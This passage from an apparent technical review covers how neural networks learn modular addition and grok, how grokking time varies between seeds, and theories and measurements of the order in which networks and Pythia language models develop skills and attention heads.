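McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the different solutions networks learn for modular addition share one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together determine its remainder modulo 15. A prime modulus has no such factors, but a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to evenly spaced numbers, which approximate a class of numbers with the same remainder. Combining several frequencies leaves only one possible answer.

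At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, since both combine evidence from a few frequencies, though they would still differ in how they combine a and b. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, compares the shapes formed by whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and finds them equivalent whether attention is uniform or learned. If this is right, the networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as clocks and pizzas don't differ even in how they combine a and b.

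The Fourier method that these networks learn may come more from the task than from the network. In 2025, Mallinar and colleagues found the same method in a learning algorithm that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent, according to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

### Grokking time and delay

Grokking time usually means the step at which accuracy on unseen examples first passes a threshold, which differs between studies. Grokking delay is the number of steps between fitting the training examples and reaching that threshold. The recent measurements come from Manning-Coe and colleagues; Truong and colleagues' entropy study; Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026); Truong, Truong and colleagues' *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026); and Song and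 Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026).

| Study | Training accuracy needed | Accuracy on unseen examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kataria | Above 99% | Above 95% |
| Truong and colleagues, entropy | Not part of the measure | 99% |
| Truong and colleagues, first passage | 99% | 99% |
| Song and Ye | 99% | 98% |
| Manning-Coe and colleagues | Within 5% of the run's best | Within 5% of the run's best |

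Manning-Coe and colleagues call the delay "grokking time" and count a run as grokking only if the delay is longer than the time the run took to fit its training data.

How much seeds appear to vary depends on whether variation is measured in grokking time or in the delay between fitting the training data and grokking. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If every run fits its training data at step 200, and the runs grok at step 300 on average with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the CV is 10% for grokking time but 30% for the delay.

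### Variation between seeds

Kataria trained simple feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using 384 combinations of settings with one seed each, then repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds. The median coefficient of variation of grokking time across seeds was 8%.

The paper's text gives a maximum CV of 18%, for a configuration with weak weight decay, near the boundary where grokking starts to fail. That configuration is missing from the paper's table of ten, where the largest CV is 68% and the next largest is 13.6%. The 68% comes from a fast configuration with strong weight decay, in which one of the five runs never grokked and the other four took 350 steps on average. In another configuration, the CV is zero because all five runs grokked at step 300. The published figures are consistent with accuracy being checked every 100 steps, which would hide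 smaller differences between fast runs.

Grokking time varied more in Truong and colleagues' entropy study, which trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 using 20% of the possible pairs. Five seeds grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500, which gives a CV of 49%, or 12% without the slowest run. A separate set of ten seeds had a mean of 14,360 steps, and its confidence interval implies a CV of roughly 28%. These CVs are all well below the 100% expected if grokking were a single random event with a constant chance of happening at each step.

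In the first-passage study, the CV of grokking time within a setting was about 20%. That figure may mix different kinds of runs, since the ten runs in the calibration setting include two architectures and two tasks. Truong and colleagues also report a CV of 32% over 13 seeds for the fitted rate at which the weights shrink before grokking. This number is unreliable because, according to another appendix, the data contained duplicate entries and only three distinct runs of the same transformer on the same addition task. The reported median and lower quartile of the rate are both 0.27, which could happen if copies of one run made up much of the sample. The seed in this study also determines which pairs the network trains on, so the variation does not come from initialization alone.

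All these CVs leave out runs that never grok. On the Ising task, Manning-Coe and colleagues found one seed that persistently failed to grok when the starting weights were large, even over 100,000 epochs of training. The starting weights probably caused the failure, since each update used all 300 training images, which rules out data order. The paper reports five Ising seeds in the main text but ten in an appendix, so the failure rate could be 20% or 10%. On modular addition, every seed reached 100% accuracy.

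Song and Ye dealt with such variation by counting a size as grokking consistently only if every seed showed a delay. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo p, with ten seeds per size, and checked whether the shortest of the ten delays was above zero. For p = 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried met this condition. Some runs may still have grokked, since one seed without a delay disqualifies a size. The condition is also harder to meet with more seeds. If each run has a 95% chance of a delay, all ten runs will have one only about 60% of the time.

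### Why the share of variance depends on the sweep

Kataria estimates that initialization accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. This sounds as if the seed hardly matters, but the percentage depends on how widely he varied everything else. His fitted rule is

grokking time ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

where H is the network's width, D the fraction of pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Kataria varied D from 0.3 to 0.97, which by this rule changes grokking time by a factor of 11. He also varied both η and λ by a factor of 30, which changes it by factors of about 5 and 9. The seed's share is

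share = seed variance / (seed variance + variance from settings)

so a wide sweep makes the denominator large. Suppose different seeds always give a standard deviation of 0.2 in the natural logarithm of grokking time, or about 20%:

| Standard deviation due to settings | Typical change in grokking time | Share due to seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Factor of 5 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | Factor of 1.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | Factor of 1.2 | 50% |
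| 0 | None | 100% |

The seeds behave the same way in every row. The top row is close to Kataria's sweep, judging by his exponents and range of settings. The bottom row represents repeated runs of a single configuration, where the seed explains all of the variation.

The rule alone leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. Kataria attributes about 13 percentage points of this to settings he did not vary, but settings held constant cannot cause variation. More probably, the rule does not fit perfectly, or seeds matter more than they appeared to in the ten repeated configurations. The sweep cannot separate these explanations because it used one seed per configuration.

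### Forecasting grokking within a run

Test accuracy barely changes before grokking, so researchers have looked for quantities that do. Truong and colleagues' entropy study uses the activations of the last hidden layer. If pᵢ is the share of their variance along direction i, out of d directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −(1/log d) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

One measure of how evenly the activations spread over directions is 1 if they use all directions equally and 0 if they use only one. In the ten runs, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. With 128 directions, this is like going from 44 equally used directions to 19. By a second measure, the activations lined up more closely with the Fourier waves over the same period. All five repeated seeds followed this path, though one took nearly three times as long as another.

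The researchers fitted a formula for the remaining time:

steps left ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.75, the formula predicts about 9,700 more steps before grokking. It explains 54% of the variance in remaining time, and Truong and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of about ±6,000 steps, which is wide for runs that grok at step 14,360 on average. The formula predicts about 1,300 more steps for a run at H = 0.65, but that run might already have grokked, since the entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across seeds.

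The 4.1% error in the abstract is much less useful than it sounds, because it applies one step before grokking. A fairer test compares the entropy formula with a forecast that ignores the network and subtracts the elapsed steps from the average grokking time. Judging by the spread of the ten seeds, that forecast's typical error would be about 4,000 steps, against about 3,000 for the entropy formula. The study compared entropy with six other predictors, but not with elapsed time.

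Falling entropy also does not guarantee grokking. In a feed-forward network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy dropped to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that feed-forward networks are not suited to learning Fourier waves. But most of Kataria's feed-forward networks grokked, so the cause must be more specific to the modulo-41 experiment.

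The first-passage study uses the weights instead. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. After the network has fitted its training data, weight decay shrinks V roughly exponentially, and grokking occurs near a threshold V*:

delay ≈ (1 / 2κηλ) · log( V_mem / V* )

Here V_mem is the value of V when the network has just fitted its training data, and κ is a measured correction for the AdamW optimizer. With κ = 0.252, η = 0.001, λ = 1, V_mem = 11,800 and V* = 2,501, the predicted delay is about 3,080 steps, close to the transformers' actual delay. With κ and V* fixed in advance, the average prediction error was 17.7% on 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays in those runs differed by up to a factor of 41.

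The formula has good accuracy across settings, but it can explain little of the difference between seeds. Within one setting, only V_mem varies, and a 10% higher V_mem adds just 190 steps. The average error is also about as large as the reported variation between seeds.

Interventions support the idea that shrinking weights help cause grokking, but not that V alone does. When Truong and colleagues held V constant or switched off weight decay after the network had fitted the training data, none of six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three normal runs did. In three other runs, they shrank all the weights by 10% at once. The formula predicts that this should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps, but the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. They suggest that the weights must also change direction, which uniform shrinking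 does not make them do.

Kataria's results partly agree with the first-passage study. In all 14 runs with a clear delay between fitting the training data and grokking, the weights shrank during the delay, to a median of 42% of their earlier size. Squaring this gives 18% for V, compared with the first-passage study's thresholds of about 20% in transformers and 27% in feed-forward networks. The size of the weights when the network fitted the training data did not predict grokking time at all, but runs whose weights shrank faster grokked sooner.

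Early signals of generalisation may not exist for every task. Manning-Coe and colleagues could follow Fourier waves forming in modular addition while test accuracy was still flat, but in the Ising task their measures showed no sign of development before the network began to generalise.

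## Theories of why the order of learning repeats

Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why repeated runs go through their early stages in nearly the same order, based on calculations of how fast a network learns each part of a task. Most of these theories concern networks that are much simpler than a language model and whose training equations researchers can solve.

### Two patterns in a linear network

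Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Its output is y = W₂W₁x, so it can only compute linear functions of its input. But each layer's updates depend on the other layer's weights, which is enough to produce plateaus followed by sudden improvement.

Suppose such a network learns the properties of animals and plants. The correlations between inputs and outputs in its training data divide into independent patterns. One might separate all animals from all plants, and another might separate robins from canaries. Each pattern has a strength s, which is a singular value of the input–output correlation matrix. Patterns that involve many items and properties have a larger s.

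Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each pattern starts with its own direction among the hidden units, so that the patterns do not interfere. Let b be the weight from a pattern's inputs to the hidden layer, and c the weight from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength a = bc, and its error is ½(s − bc)². With a small learning rate, gradient descent gives

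τ db/dt = c(s − bc) and τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. By the product rule, da/dt is c · db/dt + b · dc/dt. If b and c start equal, they stay equal, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small it grows exponentially, at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The time is inversely proportional to the strength, apart from the logarithm, but the starting value matters only through the logarithm. Some examples:

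| Strength s | Starting value a₀ | Time to reach s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90τ |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 3.18τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ |
| 1 | 0.002 | 3.11τ |
| 1 | 0.022 | 1.90τ |

When a₀ is one thousandth, doubling the starting value of the pattern with strength 1 makes the network learn it only 10% sooner. The pattern would have to start about 22 times larger to be learned as early as a pattern of strength 2, but only 1.7 times larger to match one of strength 1.1. Differences in starting values are therefore much more likely to change the order of learning when strengths are nearly equal. Smaller initial weights make the order more robust. If a₀ is one millionth, the two factors rise to about 700 and 3.2.

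Seeds also reverse the order less often in wider networks. With small random weights, a pattern's effective starting value is a sum of one random contribution per hidden unit, so across seeds it varies by about √(2/H) of its mean, where H is the number of hidden units. For patterns with strengths of 1.1 and 1, this gives a reversal in about 20% of runs with 10 hidden units and about 0.4% with 100. These figures are rough because they ignore early competition between the patterns.

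Saxe and colleagues tested their formula in simulations with artificial data, where 32 items had 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the learning curves of linear networks with small random initial weights, although competition between patterns delayed learning somewhat. It also approximated the curves of a network with a nonlinear tanh function, but they warn that this match probably depends on the task. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses linear networks to model how people acquire concepts. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and a linear network does the same on tree-like data because the broad distinctions are the stronger patterns.

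### From one saddle to the next

The plateaus in a linear network occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. There is a saddle point where all the weights are zero, so a network with very small initial weights starts near it. The network moves away in the direction that grows fastest, which corresponds to the strongest pattern. Once it has learned that pattern, the weights for the other patterns are still near zero, so it is close to another saddle point. This process repeats, which makes the loss fall in steps, and is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

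*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the idea to convolutional networks, networks with other nonlinear functions, and simplified attention. If a narrow network's gradient is zero, adding a hidden unit with zero weights usually leaves it at zero, so the solutions at which a narrow network would stop are also stationary points of a wider one. Two units with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they continue to act as a single unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for long stretches of training, and add an effective unit each time it leaves a saddle. "Simple" here means that a network needs few neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

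Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why some weights grow before others. In linear networks, the cause is the data. All hidden units grow fastest along the strongest pattern, and when that pattern's weights reach a size of about 1, the weights for the next pattern have a size of about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

where ε is the initial scale and s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.03 if the second pattern is half as strong as the first, but 0.5 if it is 90% as strong. Nearly tied patterns therefore grow together, without a clear plateau between them.

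In simplified attention, heads learn one after another because their initial weights differ in size. Each head's output multiplies several of its own weights together, so the head grows roughly as dv/dt = v², which favours whichever head starts largest. Suppose two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller is still only about 0.009, whereas under exponential growth at equal rates it would be at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that giving all patterns equal strength removes the later plateaus in linear networks but not in simplified attention.

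A related theory predicts when each step happens. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) divides the neurons of a two-layer network into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. Dormant neurons first turn towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, then grow. The first to reach a size of about 1 becomes active, the active neurons adjust to one another, and the process repeats among the remaining dormant neurons. Attention heads in the paper's simplified transformer compete in the same way to become active first, much as Singh and colleagues suggested for induction heads.

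Kunin and colleagues applied this theory to modular addition, giving the network each number as a shifted copy of one fixed list of values. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves in that list from largest to smallest. Training followed this order in a test modulo 20 with three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. In the usual version of the task, each number is an arbitrary symbol, and the list has a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. This list contains every frequency equally, so under the theory the starting weights determine which ones the network learns. This fits the finding that networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies.

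### Simpler statistics first

Other theories start from the training data instead of the weights. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposes a "distributional simplicity bias", in which networks respond first to simple statistics of the training data, such as averages, and later to more complicated relationships. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) applies this idea to transformers.

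The simplest case is the best constant answer, the single output that gives the lowest loss if the network ignores its input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves that linear networks with bias terms learn this answer early. A bias is a number that the network adds to an output regardless of the input, so training can improve it before the network can tell inputs apart. For a language model, the best constant answer is the overall frequency of each token, so this result is consistent with the early stage when repeated runs are most alike.

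Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, tested a later step of this kind, from ignoring a clue to using it. He trained a transformer with about 600,000 weights on strings that each had K possible answers, followed by a short selector that determined which was right. A model that ignores the selector can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/K, for a loss of log K (3.0 nats when K = 20). The loss fell to about log K within a few hundred steps. It stayed there, often for thousands of steps, and then dropped to near zero.

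But the model did not always learn a simpler statistic as a separate stage. In another version, two selectors together determined the answer, one choosing among 5 groups and the other among the 4 answers in a group. Using only one selector would have lowered the loss partway, but the loss fell from log 20 to near zero without a plateau.

Researchers also define "simple" in several ways, such as by how slowly a function varies with its input or how sensitive it is to small changes, and Das and colleagues point out that these definitions are not equivalent. Researchers can therefore test the claim that networks learn simple things first only if they specify a measure of simplicity beforehand. The statistical account has such a measure for text, since n-gram predictors have a natural order, but it does not by itself predict how long each stage lasts.

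*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work on a different simplicity bias that comes from the architecture. Randomly drawn weights that happen to fit the training data tend to give the same functions that gradient descent finds, and gradient-free optimizers can also produce networks that generalize. This bias could explain why separate runs end with similar functions, but it does not explain the order in which they learn, because drawing weights at random involves no stages of learning.

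### Skills that depend on other skills

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, offer a reason why some things must come before others. Suppose each input is a list of d coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. Compare two targets:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both targets depend on the same four flips. With the longer target, the network can learn z₁ first, because z₁ alone correlates with the answer. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. With the shorter target, knowing three or fewer of the flips gives no information about the answer, so the network has to find all four together.

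The leap of a target is the largest number of new variables that the network has to find at once, if it adds the terms in the best possible order. The longer target has a leap of 1 and the shorter a leap of 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps for a target with leap L grows roughly as

d^max(L − 1, 1)

With 100 coin flips, this gives on the order of 100 steps for the longer target and 1,000,000 for the shorter, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The shorter target takes more steps because the useful part of the gradient starts at about d^(−(k−1)/2) when k variables are missing, which is 1 for one variable and 0.001 for four.

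They illustrated this by training a network with 300 hidden neurons on a target with four terms, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 coin flips respectively. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new one. The signal for a later term is very weak until the network has learned the earlier ones, so the order here does not depend on which of several rates is largest, and an unusual starting weight is unlikely to reverse it.

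Abbe and colleagues proved only a restricted version of the conjecture, for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with a modified form of SGD, on normally distributed inputs and a limited class of targets. They proved the sequence of saddles only for leaps that increase during training. The conjecture also assumes independent inputs, whereas the words in a text depend strongly on one another. Induction heads resemble the second step of such a staircase because they use information from previous-token heads, but the theory does not cover attention.

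### Skills in order of frequency

In the quantization model that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023, a task consists of many separate skills, and a network learns the most frequently used ones first. Kunin and colleagues cite it among the work suggesting that smooth scaling curves may be the sum of many small jumps. If so, a network could learn in stages even when its loss curve is smooth.

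The linear network gives a reason to expect this order. Suppose that each example uses only one skill, that a skill appears in a share p of the examples, and that its full strength is 1. Only those examples contribute to its gradient, so

τ da/dt = 2pa(1 − a) and t = (τ/2p) · ln(1/a₀ − 1)

A skill that appears half as often in the training data takes twice as long to learn. On this view, frequency is one source of a pattern's strength, and the order in which networks learn skills with similar frequencies should vary from seed to seed.

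This account fits Chang and colleagues' results on language models well, because how early a model learned a token depended mostly on the token's frequency. But frequency cannot explain why a model learns word frequencies before it learns to use context, since every prediction can benefit from both.

It is also unclear what counts as one skill. In Sahasrabudhe's experiments, the length of the plateau depended on the number of string–selector pairs, D, not on K. With 10,000 pairs, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps for every K from 5 to 36, and with 20,000 pairs it lasted about 3,950. Across his main sweep, it grew as D^1.19. If each pair is a skill, the account predicts roughly this, because doubling D halves how often each pair appears. But Sahasrabudhe found evidence of a shared mechanism. None of the 200 strings he sampled was mostly solved halfway through the plateau, and nearly all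 were solved by 1.5 times its length. If using the selector is a single skill, every example requires it whatever the value of D, so frequency doesn't explain the longer plateau.

### Why escape times vary

A network near a saddle has to wait until a small displacement has grown large. Let x₀ be the initial displacement along the fastest-growing direction, λ its growth rate and X the size at which the loss visibly falls. Then x = x₀e^(λt), and the escape time is

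t = (1/λ) · ln(X/x₀)

If x₀ is normally distributed across seeds with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the escape time is 1.1/λ for any σ. The mean is about (ln(X/σ) + 0.64)/λ. If X is 1,000 times σ, the mean is 7.5/λ and the CV is 15%. Noise from the choice of batches adds displacements during training. The earliest have the most time to grow, so in this model their combined effect is like that of a random start.

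The logarithm does not apply to every network. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, let the first r layers of a deep network start at a small scale ε and the others at a normal scale. How the escape time depends on ε is determined by r, not by the total depth:

| Layers that start small, r | Escape time grows as | Effect of reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.005 |
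|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Almost none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | About 15% longer |
| 3 | 1/ε | About twice as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | About four times as long |

In every row, the time is also inversely proportional to the overall correlation between the inputs and the target, a property of the data that all seeds share. Chance differences in the size of the starting weights therefore have little effect on timing when two layers start small, but could have a large effect when four do. The theory covers only the first escape, in fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. In that setting, several features leave the saddle together, in proportions set by the data, so a plateau followed by a drop does not necessarily mean the network learned a single feature.

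Sahasrabudhe measured how many steps the loss took to fall below half of log K, using three seeds in each of nine conditions. The CV ranged from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%. The only condition available at the learning rate he used for most experiments had a mean of 10,867 steps and a standard deviation of 3,349. These values are uncertain, because with three normally distributed results the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the estimate. The table also omits conditions in which any seed failed to finish within 50,000 steps, which excludes the settings with the slowest runs. Every CV was above the 15% in the example above, and the range overlaps with the spread of grokking times in small networks.

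His experiments also conflict with the simple escape model, in which more noise means a larger displacement and a faster escape. When he raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which makes each update larger and noisier, the wait grew from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. He measured the curvature of the loss on the plateau and found an escape direction about 560 times shallower than the steepest direction. He attributes the longer wait to noise that pushes mostly along steep directions and makes it harder for the network to follow the shallow one. However, he did not measure the direction of the noise, and the comparison used one seed. In his repeated runs with 5,000 pairs, the average wait did not rise steadily with the learning rate. It was 2,850 steps at 0.005, 3,250 at 0.007 and 2,183 at 0.01.

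### Why timing can repeat when location does not

In the linear network, a run's hidden units can differ completely from another's while the two learn at exactly the same speed. Saxe and colleagues' starting weights have the form

W₁ = R · D₁ · Vᵀ and W₂ = U · D₂ · Rᵀ

where U and V come from the data, D₁ and D₂ hold the initial sizes, and R is an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer. In the product W₂W₁, R cancels out. Two runs with different R therefore have identical learning curves but represent each pattern with different combinations of hidden units.

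Attention heads can be permuted but not arbitrarily rotated, and this permutation symmetry has a similar effect. If the network can leave a saddle by developing head 1, it can also leave by developing head 2 at the same growth rate. The data and architecture determine that rate, and the seed determines which head develops.

Interchangeable heads can make the timing more regular. Suppose eight heads grow independently at the same rate λ from random starts. Each is equally likely to escape first, but the time of the first escape depends on the largest of the eight displacements, which varies less than a single one. The standard deviation of the escape time falls from 1.1/λ with one head to about 0.3/λ with eight, and in the earlier example the CV falls from 15% to about 5%.

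This would account for the regular timing of previous-token heads in the Pythia runs, but only partly for their varying location. The symmetry applies only within a layer, so heads in different layers may grow at different rates. For the strongest head to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, the two layers would need nearly equal growth rates, or one would need a large random advantage. Nearly equal rates would also give nearly equal escape times, so the timing could still agree. Measuring the growth rates of candidate heads in each layer early in training would test this explanation.

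### How far the theories reach

Most of these results assume gradient descent with very small steps, and another optimizer can change the order. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified form of Muon, which makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight update equal. In a linear network, the weights for every pattern then grow at the same constant speed. Since *a* is the product of two such weights, it grows as the square of time and reaches the pattern's strength *s* at a time proportional to √*s*. If patterns of strength 1 and 2 start together, the weaker one finishes in about 71% of the time the stronger one takes, whereas ordinary gradient descent would learn the stronger one first.

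Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. The network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon. Their theory of a simplified attention model predicts that gradient descent learns attention heads one at a time, while a simplified Muon learns them all together. The order of learning therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data, and repeated runs agree on it partly because they use the same optimizer.

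Zhang and colleagues found that larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus, and that networks with large enough initial weights generally do not move from saddle to saddle, though those with intermediate weights still learn roughly from simple to complex. Small initial weights do not guarantee the full sequence either. A two-layer tanh network that starts with small weights behaves like a linear one at first, but it probably does not reach the next saddle, because proportional units do not stay proportional once the function is no longer linear.

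The theory is also less complete for deep networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that along the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the largest singular value in a later layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, or twice any other in layer 16. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the full course of training remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Formal results on the full course so far concern linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data.

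Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a network might become more complex by bringing whole layers into use instead of single units, and they leave open which layers would add units at each step. The theories offer plausible reasons why stages repeat, but researchers cannot yet use them to predict the training step at which induction heads will form from a collection of text and a transformer's settings. That prediction would require the equivalent of s for that ability, and in a deep network its value can change as other parts of the network learn.

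## How timing and order change with model size

Models of different sizes cannot agree on every measure of training time at once. Suppose a model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion train on the same batches, and both form induction heads after 2 billion tokens. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a run is

compute ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The table compares the two models at this point. The losses are invented, but the larger model usually does have a lower loss after the same amount of text.

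| Measure at the onset | 160M model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Compute (operations) | 1.9 · 10¹⁸ | 1.4 · 10²⁰ |
| Loss | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Tokens per parameter | 12.5 | 0.17 |
| Share of a run of 20 tokens per parameter | 63% | 0.8% |

A rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For the 410M Pythia model, this gives 8.2 billion tokens, the figure van der Wal and colleagues cite as optimal. By the same rule, a 70M model would stop training after 1.4 billion tokens, before its induction heads had formed. Saying that an event happens "at the same time" in small and large models therefore usually means that it happens after the same number of tokens.

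Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They all use the same batch size, so if two sizes reach a stage of development after the same number of tokens, they also reach it after the same number of steps. Comparing only Pythia models therefore cannot show whether the timing depends on tokens or steps.

### Heads that form at similar token counts

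Olsson and colleagues made the first claim of this kind. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from a longer context. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and remained there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The timing and the final value were similar across model sizes, except that one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from longer contexts.

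The timing was measured less precisely in the large models because each had only 15 saved snapshots. An equal score of 0.4 also does not mean that all sizes use context equally well. Larger models already have a lower loss at the 50th token, and Olsson and colleagues note that reducing the loss by the same amount is probably harder from a lower starting point.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed more kinds of head through the Pythia runs. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom reached the shop, Ann handed a coin to" with "Tom". Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two tested whether the models matched verbs to their subjects and pronouns to the usual gender of a name.

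For each task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried signals from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names exchanged. They then scored the attention heads in each circuit for four behaviours:

- Induction heads support both the name task and the year task.
- Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and help with the year task.
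- Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it.
- Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict again.

In most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. That range is a small part of a 300-billion-token run, but the timing could still differ up to fourfold between sizes. The checkpoints, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, are also too far apart to rule out differences in the timing of induction heads. Heads could form almost twice as early in one model as in another and still first appear at the same checkpoint.

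Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads probably caused the improvement in performance. But they counted only heads inside the circuit, and they acknowledge that circuits found before a model can do the task are not generally meaningful. A head that already behaved like a name-mover might therefore not have been counted until the model learned the task, which would make the two curves rise together.

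A later stage also seems to come at a similar point in different sizes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a word that needs one. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it helped:

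score = p(right answer, with the average inserted) − p(right answer, without it)

In seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, induction heads appeared near step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model, so either figure could be off several-fold, but the sixteenfold gap makes the order fairly secure. The 70M model is a doubtful case because its function-vector scores stayed very low. They suggest it may be too small to develop such heads.

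Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and the researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. If so, models of every size would have to develop the two kinds of head in the same order. An experiment could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

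### The same heads in larger circuits

Heads that form at the same time in small and large models can differ in importance by the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads and function-vector heads separately and measured how well the model could still learn a task from ten examples in the prompt. In the 70M model, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off function-vector heads still did considerable harm, but switching off induction heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed on.

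Larger models also use more components for the same task. Tigges and colleagues measured the correlation between model size and the average number of components in each task's circuit. It was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both the name task and verb agreement, and 0.9 for years, but they used only six model sizes, from 70M to 2.8B parameters.

The method for solving the name task was more consistent. In the finished 160M model, induction heads detect which name has appeared twice. A second group, called S-inhibition heads, passes this information on, and the name-mover heads then attend to the other name. To check each link, Tigges and colleagues compared the harm from disabling that group of heads with the harm from disabling everything that could feed the next step:

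importance of a link = effect of disabling the chosen heads / effect of disabling all possible inputs

In models from 160M to 2.8B, the ratios were generally above 50% from when the circuit formed until the end of training. They were above 70% for the heads that contribute directly to the answer. The circuits still differed in some details. Unlike the 160M model's circuit, those of the larger models included heads that respond to repeated words without being induction heads.

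The individual heads were less stable than the method. In the 160M model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed level. Comparing two model sizes at the end of training can therefore identify different heads than comparing them at an earlier checkpoint, even if both models used the same method throughout.

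### Word predictions across sizes

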